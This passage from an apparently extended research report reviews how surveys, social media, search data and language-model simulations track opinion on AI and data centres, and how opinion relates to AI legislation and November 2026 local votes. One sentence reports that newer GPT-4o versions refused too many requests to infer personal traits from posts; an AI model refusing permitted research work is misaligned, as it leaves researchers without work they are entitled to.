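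PoSSUM's typical error on the margin between the parties was 7.3 points across all states and about 3 points in the seven most competitive. Cerina compared it with each pollster in the states that pollster had polled. PoSSUM's error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 2.2 points larger than that of AtlasIntel, another polling firm, and overall it was about as accurate as the average pollster. But it was overconfident, because its 90% ranges contained the true margin in 61% of states rather than about 90%.

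Some of the errors came from the language model. PoSSUM estimated that Hispanic voters had moved about 1 point towards the Republicans since 2020, whereas the average of other polls showed a move of nearly 19 points. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and labelled many Hispanic Republicans as white. PoSSUM also overestimated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points, possibly because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, when minor candidates were polling better.

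This last error matters most for tracking views on AI, because it suggests that a model may mix an old picture of public opinion with new evidence. Cerina checked whether PoSSUM's five polls rose and fell with the polling average, but the results were inconclusive. Most groups showed no sign of moving with the average, and YouGov's polls did about as badly on the same check, so five polls were evidently too few. Cerina also had to keep using an old version of GPT-4o, because newer ones refused too many requests to infer personal traits. A researcher could not count on keeping an old version for a series lasting years.

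Opinion on AI would be harder to infer than a vote. Many people reveal their party in their posts, but a person's last 40 posts may not mention AI. GPT-4o would then have to infer the person's opinion from their age, job and politics, and the result would reflect the model's assumptions about such people more than anything the person had written.

### Language models in place of respondents

Other researchers ask a language model what people think instead of using posts. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender.

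In the first method, GPT-4o mini played a member of a group, such as a conservative white woman, and answered each question 20 times. It often gave the same answer every time, so a divided group looked unanimous. In the second, the researchers asked the model once for the percentage of the group that would choose each answer. The second method was closer to the survey than the first in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and needed far fewer requests. The model was less accurate about conservatives.

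Gong and colleagues could also predict about half of the variation in the second method's accuracy from the question and the group alone. A pollster could therefore use the model where it is likely to be right and interview people where it isn't. But the study used only one model and one year's survey, so it could not show whether the model would detect a change in opinion. The survey also came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of the results.

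Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined change over time in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*. They compared five polls with almost daily predictions from nine language model set-ups during the 2024 campaign of how voters would rate the candidates in exit polls. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models predicted more than 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and varied in direction.

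The predictions also didn't follow events. Many models repeated the same figure for days, and GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed. With web access, some models changed their answers more often but were no more accurate. Three of the five polls covered all adults, while the models had to predict the views of voters, but this mismatch could not explain errors of 30 points. Parikh and colleagues asked 2024 models simple questions, so newer models or more careful prompting might do better.

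Technology may be a weak subject for these models. Mao, Tao and Wang (2025), in *MindVote*, tested 15 of them on 3,918 polls that users had posted on Reddit and Weibo, including one about how threatened people felt by AI replacing their jobs. On average, the models did worse on technology and entertainment than on social issues. The best model scored about 70% on a scale where 0% is predicting an even split between the answers and 100% is the best possible score. Three models that other researchers had trained on survey answers did worse than ordinary versions.

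### Simulated views on data centres

Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, simulated opinion on data centres, a subject close to AI. They created 1,000 imaginary residents each for Taylor County, Texas, and Loudoun County, Virginia, matched to census figures, and had GPT-5 answer 13 questions about a proposed data centre for each resident. In Taylor County, 44% of the simulated residents supported the project and 2% opposed it. In Loudoun County, which already has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, 10% supported it and 15% opposed it.

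The results depended heavily on the model. When the researchers repeated the Taylor County poll with Qwen-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 91% of simulated residents thought the economic effects would be positive, compared with 20% with GPT-5. Almost none distrusted the government to regulate the project, compared with 40% with GPT-5. These differences are far larger than the margin of error in a real poll of 1,000 people, which is about 3 points.

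Wu and colleagues compared their results with a national poll by Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, in which 44% of voters supported a data centre nearby and 42% opposed one. They considered the poll too different from their study for a numerical comparison but found similar topics in both. Water use and electricity costs were the main objections in both, and tax revenue was a leading benefit. This overlap is weak evidence that the simulation works, because news coverage of data centres often mentions the same topics.

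The researchers also proposed comparing the simulated answers with a small real poll and using the size of the errors to set a range around later simulated results, but they couldn't afford to do this. The range would also be reliable only if later errors were like the earlier ones, and opinion on data centres has since changed enormously, as three polls show. The poll figures are the percentages opposed to a data centre nearby.

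| Poll | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 42 (August 2025) | 75 (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49 (February–March 2026) | 61 (June–July 2026) |
| POLITICO | 28 (January 2026) | 50 (October 2026) |

The later Heatmap figure comes from NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The last row comes from POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), whose question was about data centres within three miles of people's homes. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports another poll, in which 69% were opposed. The levels differ with the wording and the sample, but opposition rose by at least 12 points in all three repeated polls.

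A model whose training data ended in mid-2025 has no information about this change, so it would probably reproduce the even split of that summer. A more capable model with the same cutoff would have the same problem. With web access, it could look up the latest polls, but it would then be summarising surveys instead of replacing them. There is no evidence that any simulation can detect a change in opinion about AI before a survey has reported it.

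### Adding online data to polls

Online data can supplement surveys. Conrad and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Smith and Gustafson of about 100 US Senate races between 2008 and 2012. Smith and Gustafson began with a model that predicted each result from polls, the president's approval rating, economic indicators and whether a candidate already held the seat. They then added the number of views of each candidate's Wikipedia page on a logarithmic scale, so that a rise from 1,000 views to 2,000 counted as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

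The first model was already quite accurate, and the page views improved it significantly. Using them meant assuming that people who look up a candidate are more likely to vote for them, which isn't always true, since voters also look up candidates after a scandal. But the page views only had to explain part of what the polls had missed, and 100 results were enough to check whether they did. According to Conrad and colleagues, researchers have more often tried to replace surveys with social media data than to supplement them, although replacement is the more ambitious aim.

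### A fair test for an online signal

The same approach gives a fair test for any online signal of opinion on AI. The signal has to beat the persistence baseline, which uses the latest survey result, *y*(*t*), as the forecast for the next survey. The competing forecast adds the signal:

forecast of *y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *a* + *c* × *x*

In this formula, *x* is the change in the signal between the latest survey and the start of interviews for the next one, and *a* and *c* are constants. The researcher first decides how to measure the signal, including the search terms, software and number of days to average. They estimate *a* and *c* from the early surveys, forecast the next one, record the errors of the forecast and the baseline, add the new result to the data and repeat. The signal is useful if its forecasts have smaller errors on average than the baseline's. Researchers used much the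 same method to correct Google Flu Trends, by adding search data to past official figures.

Pew's six readings of concern about AI are too few for this test. They give only five changes (+1, +14, −1, −1 and +2). If the researcher used the first three to estimate *a* and *c*, only two would be left for testing. A worthless signal with an even chance of beating the baseline on each change would beat it on both one time in four.

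Another problem is that the 14-point jump would largely determine *c*, while the other four changes are small enough to be sampling error. Even a signal that matched true opinion exactly could show little improvement over the baseline on those four. In 2026, such a signal would typically have missed Pew's published figure by 0.9 points because of sampling error in that year's survey. The baseline, which is affected by sampling error in two surveys, would have missed by about 1.2 points if opinion had not moved.

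More frequent surveys would make the test possible. If a signal really beats the baseline 70% of the time, a researcher would need about 37 forecasts (not counting the surveys used to estimate *a* and *c*) to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual one-in-20 significance threshold. That would take 37 years with yearly surveys, about nine with quarterly ones and about three with monthly ones.

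Monthly surveys would not be enough to test an online signal if opinion hardly moved, as with overall concern about AI since 2023. A monthly poll of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5 has a margin of error of about 5.4 points on each month-to-month change, so nearly all of the movement in its results would be noise. An average of the last few polls would then be a better forecast than the latest poll alone, and the online signal should have to beat that average too.

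Data centres would make a better test, because opposition to them has risen enough that there is a real change to detect. POLITICO and the polling company PF Global publish new surveys every month, but even if every survey had asked about data centres, January to October would give only nine month-to-month changes. Opposition rose over the year, and the number of posts about data centres probably did too, so any count that kept growing would beat a forecast of no change. The signal should therefore also have to beat a forecast that opposition will keep rising at its recent rate.

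A weekly opt-in poll corrected with MRP, like the one on Xbox, would be a cheaper way to get frequent readings. *High-Frequency Polling*, a chapter based on the Xbox research, recommends such polls for tracking opinion continually. Within a year, they could supply enough readings to test whether posts or searches track opinion. But researchers would need to check the opt-in poll against a probability sample such as Pew's, because a growing share of automated answers could look like a change in opinion.

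## Does public opinion move policy, and which part of it matters?

American lawmakers tend to follow public opinion, especially on issues that people are paying attention to, yet state policies match what the majority wants only about half the time. Studies of climate laws and of tweets by members of Congress suggest that attentive and organised groups are a better predictor of what politicians do than the average citizen is. An online signal could therefore give early warning of a law even if it misrepresents public opinion. This research concerns subjects other than AI, but it indicates what a useful signal about AI would have to capture.

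### How often policy matches opinion

Burstein's 2003 review covered 30 studies published in leading political science and sociology journals between 1990 and 2000. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe report that three-quarters of the studies linked opinion to policy, and that 35 of the 52 separate effects estimated in the studies were statistically significant. Opinion had an effect in every analysis that took an issue's salience into account. Burstein also found that the effect remained strong after accounting for interest groups, parties and elites.

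Studies that find governments respond to public opinion may overstate the effect, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects that are already prominent. *How to measure public demand for policies* (Oehl, Schaffer and Bernauer, 2017) cites Burstein among those who warned of this bias. *Democracy's Denominator* instead started from issues on the national policy agenda, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across hundreds of them between 1947 and 2000. Both findings could be right if politicians respond to opinion on the few issues that many people follow and are free to ignore it on the rest.

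Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each American state, on subjects such as abortion, education and health care. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

These two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Matsusaka (2026) distinguishes congruence, which is how close a legislator's action comes to the one constituents want, from responsiveness, which is the coefficient *β* in this equation:

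legislator's action = *α* + *β* × action constituents want + error

Suppose that support for a policy in ten states ranges from 51% to 78% in steps of three points, and that legislatures act only where support reaches 65%. Support and policy then correlate at 0.87, which is strong responsiveness, but five of the ten states lack a policy that most of their residents want. A poll showing 60% support would be poor evidence that a law was coming, and a rise from 60% to 70% would be much better evidence.

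Individual legislators seem to follow majority opinion somewhat more often than whole governments do. Matsusaka (2024) looked at laws that citizens had forced to a public vote by collecting signatures, since the results show what the majority in each district wanted. Legislators had voted with their district's majority in 66% of 4,094 votes on 32 such laws in nine states. These laws aren't typical, because each one drew enough opposition to be challenged.

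Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match opinion on more prominent issues, judging prominence by coverage in the *New York Times*. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe object that this measure treats an issue as equally prominent in every state and reflects what journalists and political elites care about. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* examined seven prominent policies on health and immigration and found some improvement in the match between policy and opinion, but many states still had policies that most of their residents opposed.

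### Why demand for a policy falls once it arrives

Laws also change opinion, which makes it harder to tell whether opinion changes laws. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, treats the public's demand for more of a policy as a gap:

*R* = *W* − *P*

Here *W* is the level of policy that people want, *P* is the level they have, and *R* is how much more they want. If the government supplies more policy, *R* shrinks, just as a thermostat turns off the heat when the room is warm. *Degrees of Democracy*, a book by Soroka and Wlezien, develops the same idea.

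Suppose the public wants AI rules with a strictness of 60 on a 100-point scale, the current rules are at 20, and the government closes half the remaining gap each year.

| Year | Strictness of rules | Demand for more | Increase in strictness by next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 55 | 5 | 2.5 |

The government followed opinion throughout, so demand has a correlation of +1 with the next year's increase in rules. But demand has a correlation of −1 with the rules already in force, and an analyst who looked only at that correlation might conclude that the government was defying the public.

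Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending from 1977 to 1991. The study measured net support for more spending as the share of survey respondents who said the country was spending too little minus the share who said it was spending too much. Because the public's preferred level of spending also changes, the analysis controlled for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. For each additional percentage point of growth in the defence budget after inflation, net support fell by 2.7 points. If feelings about the Soviet Union held steady, growth of about 4.3% would have left net support unchanged, and growth of 10% would have cut it by about 15 points. Without controlling for feelings about the Soviet Union, the correlation between budget growth and the change in net support was −0.56.

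The estimate rests on only fifteen yearly readings, but it barely changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest budget increases. The public responded less to social spending. Of five programmes, only welfare's budget clearly affected support for spending on that programme. People did respond to total spending on all five, but net support fell by only 0.18 points for each 1% increase. Wlezien suggests that the public seldom hears about the budgets of particular social programmes. A federal AI law that led the news for weeks might therefore reduce demand for regulation, while a dozen technical state rules might not.

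The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, so the answers measure demand relative to current policy. If the share answering "too little" fell after a major law, that wouldn't mean people had lost interest in regulating AI. Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't mention government, so a law should affect the answers less directly.

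The timing of surveys also affects the measured relationship between opinion and policy. Most of the public's response to a defence budget was visible in polls taken soon after the decision. An earlier study that averaged each year's polls found no response, and Wlezien points out that such averages mix opinion from before and after a decision. They hide the effect of policy on opinion and exaggerate the effect of opinion on policy.

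Politicians may also behave like thermostats. *Negative feedback, political attention, and public policy* surveyed local politicians in more than 90 Danish municipalities on seven issues over three years. Higher past spending made them less keen to spend more, but this effect weakened as an issue received more political attention, and it disappeared when attention was high. On a prominent subject such as AI, a first law might satisfy many voters without making lawmakers less keen to pass a second.

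### Climate laws in the American states

To test their two measures of salience, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe counted how many of nine climate policies each state adopted in each year from 2004 to 2010. The average was 0.53 policies per state per year, so in at least 47% of cases a state adopted nothing. Those cases let researchers check whether public concern was also high where no policy followed.

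They estimated how far each state's residents saw climate change as a problem by applying MRP, the method behind the Xbox election poll, to national polls on its seriousness. For years without a poll, they drew a straight line between the polls on either side. They measured attention with Google Trends figures for "global warming", "climate change", "acid rain" and "pollution", scoring each state against the one with the highest share of searches. They included acid rain because many people don't distinguish it clearly from climate change. They measured organisation by membership of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group.

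They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts, that controlled for internet access, income, residents' ideology, party control, neighbouring states' laws and each state's earlier adoptions. The table shows how many more policies a year the model predicts for the state with the highest value of each measure than for the state with the lowest.

| Measure | Lowest and highest states | Extra policies a year |
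|---|---|---|
| Residents who see climate change as a problem | Not named | Under 0.5 |
| Searches about environmental problems | Delaware and New York | 1.5 |
| Sierra Club membership | Mississippi and Oregon | Almost 2 |

These differences are large when the average is about half a policy a year, although comparing the two extremes makes any effect look big. Searches and membership also seemed to reinforce each other, and states with high levels of both had the most laws. States with Democratic legislatures were more likely to adopt policies, and Republican chambers often blocked them.

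The survey measure came out weakest, even though the researchers tried several ways of grouping the poll answers and reported the one that gave the strongest result. Measurement error may partly explain this. National polls give only rough estimates for small states, and rough measurement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that legislators care more about attention than about concern.

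People may have searched because a law was in the news. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe think this is unlikely, since few Americans follow state politics and more than 70% of newspapers have no full-time reporter covering it. When they used the previous year's searches instead of the same year's, the predicted difference fell from 1.5 policies to 1, and they concluded that attention comes before legislation.

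That test supports the claim that states where people search more pass more laws, but it can't show whether a rise in searches in one state comes before a law there. About 70% of the variation in the search index is between states, and much less is change over time within a state. A state's index last year is therefore close to its index this year, and New York, for example, would score high in both.

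Utah offers some evidence on change over time. Wildfires burned about 76,000 acres there in 2004, just over 300,000 in each of the next two years and 629,000 in 2007. Searches rose in a similar pattern, and the state began to adopt climate policies, having passed none in the early years. But legislators could see the fires too, and might have adopted the same policies even if nobody had searched. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe present a causal theory but acknowledge that "our model is correlational and thus cannot identify causality".

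This method also suits climate better than many other subjects, because most people who pay attention to climate change want the government to act on it. The views of people who search for immigration or AI can't be predicted in the same way, so a researcher would need to know which side they took before treating their searches as pressure for a law.

### Whom members of Congress follow

Search data by state and year are too coarse to show whether the public or politicians move first. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) used daily data instead, comparing 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from January 2013 to December 2014 with tweets from four samples of American users. The first was a random sample of about 25,000 users, chosen to represent the general public. The other three had 10,000 users each. One, which the paper called the attentive public, was made up of people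 who followed at least one of five major news outlets. The other two were made up of people who followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other, and so probably supported that party.

Software grouped words that often appeared together in the politicians' tweets into 100 topics. After discarding subjects such as Thanksgiving and merging duplicates, the researchers had 46 political issues, including gun violence, student debt and the minimum wage. They measured the share of each group's daily tweets that concerned each issue, and then modelled how these shares affected each other:

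*z*(*i*, *j*, *t*) = *α*(*j*) + sum of *β*(*i*, *k*, *p*) × *z*(*k*, *j*, *t* − *p*) + error

Here *z* is the logit of the share of group *i*'s tweets on issue *j* on day *t*, and *α* is a constant for each issue. The sum covers every group *k*, including group *i* itself and 36 large news outlets, on each of the previous seven days *p*. The coefficients *β* therefore show whether one group's attention helps predict another's after allowing for what everyone was already discussing.

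The table gives the predicted rise in attention from members of Congress, added up over 15 days, after each group raised its own attention to an issue by 10 percentage points for one day.

| Group that raised its attention | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Party's own supporters | About 3 | About 3 |
| Other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
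| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Politicians also influenced their supporters, but more weakly. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by 10 points, their supporters' attention rose by only 1.25 points. However, politicians tweet about politics far more than anyone else, so large shifts in attention are more likely to begin with them.

For an equal shift in attention to an issue, the general public had half to two-thirds as much effect on politicians as supporters did. That gap is smaller than Barberá and colleagues suggest when they conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public. The greater difference is how often each group's attention shifts, which partly explains why supporters matter more. Random Twitter users seldom discuss politics, so their attention to an issue hardly ever jumps by 10 points.

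Shifts in news outlets' attention also predicted later shifts in Congress's attention, and the outlets followed party supporters more closely than they followed the general public. A subject could therefore pass from party supporters to journalists and then to politicians, although the model can't rule out that all three noticed the same outside event at different speeds.

Because the topics came from politicians' tweets, any issue that Congress ignored entirely would be missing, which could make members look more responsive than they were. The researchers repeated the analysis with topics drawn from all the groups and reached similar conclusions. Other studies suggest that tweets are a fair guide to what politicians discuss. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* cites research that found politicians raising much the same issues on Twitter as in parliament and the media. But the analysis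 covers only what politicians discuss, not how they vote, and a topic count doesn't show whether a member adopted the supporters' position or opposed it.

### Why an unrepresentative signal can still predict a law

Political scientists have two simple models of whom lawmakers serve, as Oehl and colleagues explain. In the median voter model, politicians aim for the voter in the middle, because that voter decides elections. In interest group models, people who stand to gain or lose a lot organise more easily and fight harder, so they get more than their numbers would suggest. A good survey is the right instrument if the median voter model holds, but if interest group models hold, researchers need to measure who is pressing lawmakers and how hard.

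Suppose 60,000 adults in a district would tell a pollster that companies should need a licence to build powerful AI systems, but hardly think about it otherwise. One in 1,000 of them writes to a legislator, which makes 60 messages. Another 5,000 adults work in software and fear they would lose their jobs if licences were required. One in 20 of them writes, which makes 250 messages, so the legislator receives about four messages against licensing for every one in favour. If people post about the bill at the same rates, posts will also run about four to one against it. The posts would then match the legislator's inbox but badly misrepresent opinion in the district, where 92% of those with a view favour licensing.

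The signal works in this example only because its bias matches the bias in the pressure on the legislator. Posts from other states would add noise, because the people who write them can't vote in the district. Posts from a forum for AI enthusiasts could be just as unrepresentative and predict nothing if its members never contact anyone in government. According to research that Barberá and colleagues cite, legislators give social media messages less weight than other communications from constituents. A count of letters and calls would therefore probably be a better signal, if researchers could obtain it.

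The visibility of public opinion also matters. Oehl and colleagues argue that politicians have too little time and money to poll people on every issue, so they rely on the news to judge what the public wants. They therefore propose measuring public demand from claims that people outside government make in the press. For climate policy between 1995 and 2010, they compared these claims with surveys and Google searches in the United States, and with more limited data in Germany and Spain. They concluded that the claims were a meaningful proxy for public demand. On this reasoning, an accurate poll that gets no news coverage may have less influence than a protest that does.

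Soroka and Wlezien found that policy in the United States and Canada responded to different groups to roughly the same degree, which is evidence against the idea that a minority of the public has outsized influence. But their finding is about what governments do, while party supporters' advantage in Barberá and colleagues' data is about which subjects politicians discuss. An unrepresentative signal may therefore be more useful for predicting whether lawmakers will take up an issue than which side will win.

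### Attention without legislation

Lawmakers may also take up an issue and pass nothing. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe name gun control, immigration and climate change as issues that have often become salient in the United States with little or no government response. Opponents can stop a bill by controlling just one point in the process, such as a legislative chamber or a governor's office.

Gun violence was among the issues on which Democrats in Congress followed their supporters' tweets most closely in 2013 and 2014. In April 2013, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Tracking Democratic supporters on Twitter would have helped someone predict that Congress would debate the issue, but not that the bill would fail.

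Attention can also stop predicting new laws once most of the willing legislatures have passed them. Few states adopted any of the nine climate policies after 2010, since most of those inclined to do so already had, and some states began to withdraw from regional climate agreements. A surge in searches about climate change in 2012 would therefore have been followed by few adoptions.

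## Which signals came before political and regulatory changes on AI?

Organised groups were active before nearly every major political decision on AI since mid-2025, while general attitudes to AI barely changed in surveys. Opinion on data centres did shift in polls, which correctly indicated the results of the local votes in November 2026. But opponents were already stopping projects when an early national poll still showed an even split. No published study seems to have tested any signal against AI legislation, so comparing signals with events can illustrate how they behaved but can't prove that any of them predicts policy.

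### The decisions

An analyst who chooses which decisions to include after seeing the signals can make any signal look predictive by leaving out those it didn't precede. The table therefore lists the decisions first, including one outside the United States and one bill that failed. "Frontier" AI means the most capable models.

| Date | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Local decisions on American data centres | Opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects in three months |
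| 1 July 2025 | US Senate vote on stopping states from enforcing AI laws | Senators removed the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Governor signed it |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission's plan for the EU's AI Act | Commission proposed delaying rules on high-risk AI |
| December 2025 | New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act | Governor signed it |
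| Late in the 2026 campaign | Ratepayer Protection Act in Congress | Failed to pass |
| 3 November 2026 | 47 local ballot measures on data centres | Side favouring restrictions won 46 |

A signal counts as a hit if it moved towards the outcome in the six months before the decision, and as a miss if it stayed flat or moved the other way. It counts as a false alarm if it rose and no matching decision followed. Survey results count from their publication date, because nobody could have acted on them before then.

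The congressional midterms were held on the same day as the votes on the local measures, but they are not in the table because nobody has established how much AI contributed to the results.

### The Senate vote and the frontier AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Surveys of general attitudes gave little sign that the Senate would reject the moratorium. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI did more harm than good had been falling and reached 31% that year. Advocacy groups commissioned polls on the moratorium itself and found it unpopular, but these groups had a stake in the issue and ran each poll only once.

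Organised action was a better guide. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May, and 260 state legislators signed another in June. Several Republican senators also opposed it publicly. But none of this predicted the 99 to 1 vote to remove it. Two days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, agreed to a shorter version, then withdrew her support. After that compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it, so the margin overstates how far senators agreed about state AI laws.

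California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Both bills had the backing of AI safety groups and a majority of the legislature. Pressure from these groups therefore preceded a veto in 2024 and a new law in 2025. The progress of SB 53 itself was more informative. A group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto published their report in June 2025. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act that same month, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes.

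Some online signals rose before these two laws, but they concerned other subjects. "Clanker" became popular in July 2025 as an insult for automated phone agents, and Reddit posts about OpenAI's systems became more negative in August when the company replaced GPT-4o. Neither complaint has much to do with safety reports from AI developers, so counting these signals as successful predictions would give credit for a coincidence.

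### A European case

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, although public attitudes alone might suggest a move in the other direction. Surveys place Europeans among the people most nervous about AI, and Pew's international survey, published a month before the proposal, found more people concerned than excited about its use.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. Civil society groups wrote to the Commission opposing any delay. A count of open letters would therefore have shown that there was a dispute, but not which side would prevail.

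### Data centres: did polls or organisers move first?

Local opposition to data centres was effective before national polls registered it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that it blocked or delayed 20 proposed data centres, worth a combined $98 billion, between April and June 2025. That August, a national poll by the news site Heatmap still found voters almost evenly split over having a data centre nearby.

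Elections came next. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes special elections in Georgia in 2025 in which the effect of data centres on electricity bills became a contentious issue. Democrats won two of the five seats on the state's Public Service Commission, which Republicans had controlled for about thirty years.

Polls did not show clear majorities against local data centres until 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. The next table lists the polls alongside events. Only repeated polls by the same pollster show changes in opinion.

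| Period | Local action and politics | Opposed to a data centre nearby (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 projects blocked or delayed | No data |
| July–September 2025 | No data | Heatmap 42 |
| October–December 2025 | Two seats change hands in Georgia | No data |
| January–March 2026 | Record number of cancellations | POLITICO 28, Annenberg 49 |
| April–June 2026 | New York State weighs a three-year moratorium | Gallup about 70 |
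| July–September 2026 | Republican campaign memo warns about the issue | Annenberg 61, Heatmap 75 |
| October–3 November 2026 | Restricting side wins 46 of 47 local votes | POLITICO 50, exit polls 76 |

The record of cancellations comes from Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's research service. Axios used it in May 2026 to argue that the backlash was slowing the industry, and also cited investor notes from Morgan Stanley and Jefferies. For public opinion, Axios relied on YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Some of that rise could come from wording, because YouGov changed its answer labels twice in early 2026.

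Counts of cancelled projects need to be compared with the number proposed. Suppose developers propose 100 data centres in one quarter and opponents stop 5, and a year later they propose 400 and opponents stop 20. The number stopped has quadrupled, but the share is still 5%. Developers also drop projects because they can't get enough power or money. Nolan's figure is also weak because "blocked or delayed" combines projects that a council has rejected with those waiting for a hearing.

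Even allowing for these problems, organisers seem to have acted before national opinion shifted. That order doesn't show that organising changed people's minds. Residents of the affected towns may have turned against data centres first and then organised. A national poll would have missed this, because most of its respondents had no project nearby. Dana, the receptionist in Ohio, might have had no view of data centres until a developer applied to build one beside her dental practice.

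Local polls could settle the question, but few were taken before a decision. Wu and colleagues explain that communities usually give feedback at public hearings, often after developers have made major commitments, and that developers who commission polls tend to do so late in construction. Some of the organising also began long before the polls. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over utility costs and pollution for years.

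In July 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes toward data centers had become more negative and more partisan in six months. Days later, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) noted that opposition had risen among voters of every political leaning. Both findings can be true if opposition rose in every group but fastest among Democrats. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats drove much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

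Pew's overall measure of concern about AI hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026, so anyone following general attitudes would have missed the largest shift in American opinion on an AI-related subject that year.

### The local votes of November 2026

*Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Lundry (2026), has the fullest count of local votes on data centres. It covers 47 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the measures, with a median of about 77% of the vote, and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall.

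Other counts differ slightly. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists 41 measures with one exception, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) lists 41 with two. Definitions probably explain some of the difference. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker that Lundry built, also includes voter-approval requirements written to stop a data centre. Nine of Lundry's 47 measures didn't use the words "data center" on the ballot. The restricting side averaged 64% in those nine and 76% in the rest.

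Support for restrictions also depended on how concrete the proposal was:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on allowing data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| General planning rules | 5 | 51 |
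| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87 |

The only measure to fail was a general planning rule in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects. Polls also show more opposition to data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. A poll on the national question would therefore have been a poor guide to a town's vote.

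Polls about nearby data centres were a much better signal. Annenberg and Heatmap recorded 61% to 75% opposition in the summer, which was good reason to expect the side favouring restrictions to win almost everywhere. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new construction, as Trapnell reports.

But this result was easy to forecast. Always predicting a win for the restricting side would have been right for 46 of the 47 measures, so any other signal could have improved on that by at most one measure.

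Organising also helped put the measures on the ballot. In February 2026 the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to force four votes. About 80% voted to overturn the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign group, supported charter amendments in ten towns and villages, and all ten passed, according to Ruddock. Towns without such campaigns were less likely to hold a vote, so the results may overstate how strongly the average town opposed data centres.

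### Did AI decide the midterms?

Before the elections, people disagreed about whether data centres would matter to voters. Reason calls them "a practical non-issue as early as last year". In August 2026 a Republican Senate campaign memo reportedly described them as an anchor around the neck of Jon Husted, the party's candidate in Ohio. Just before election day, campaign workers from both parties told the *New York Post* that campaign messages attacking data centres were doing badly with voters. An NBC News poll in October found that only 3% of respondents called data centres the country's most important issue.

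The exit polls seemed to give the opposite answer. NBC News found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Much of the disagreement comes from how pollsters asked:

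| Poll | What respondents said about data centres | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
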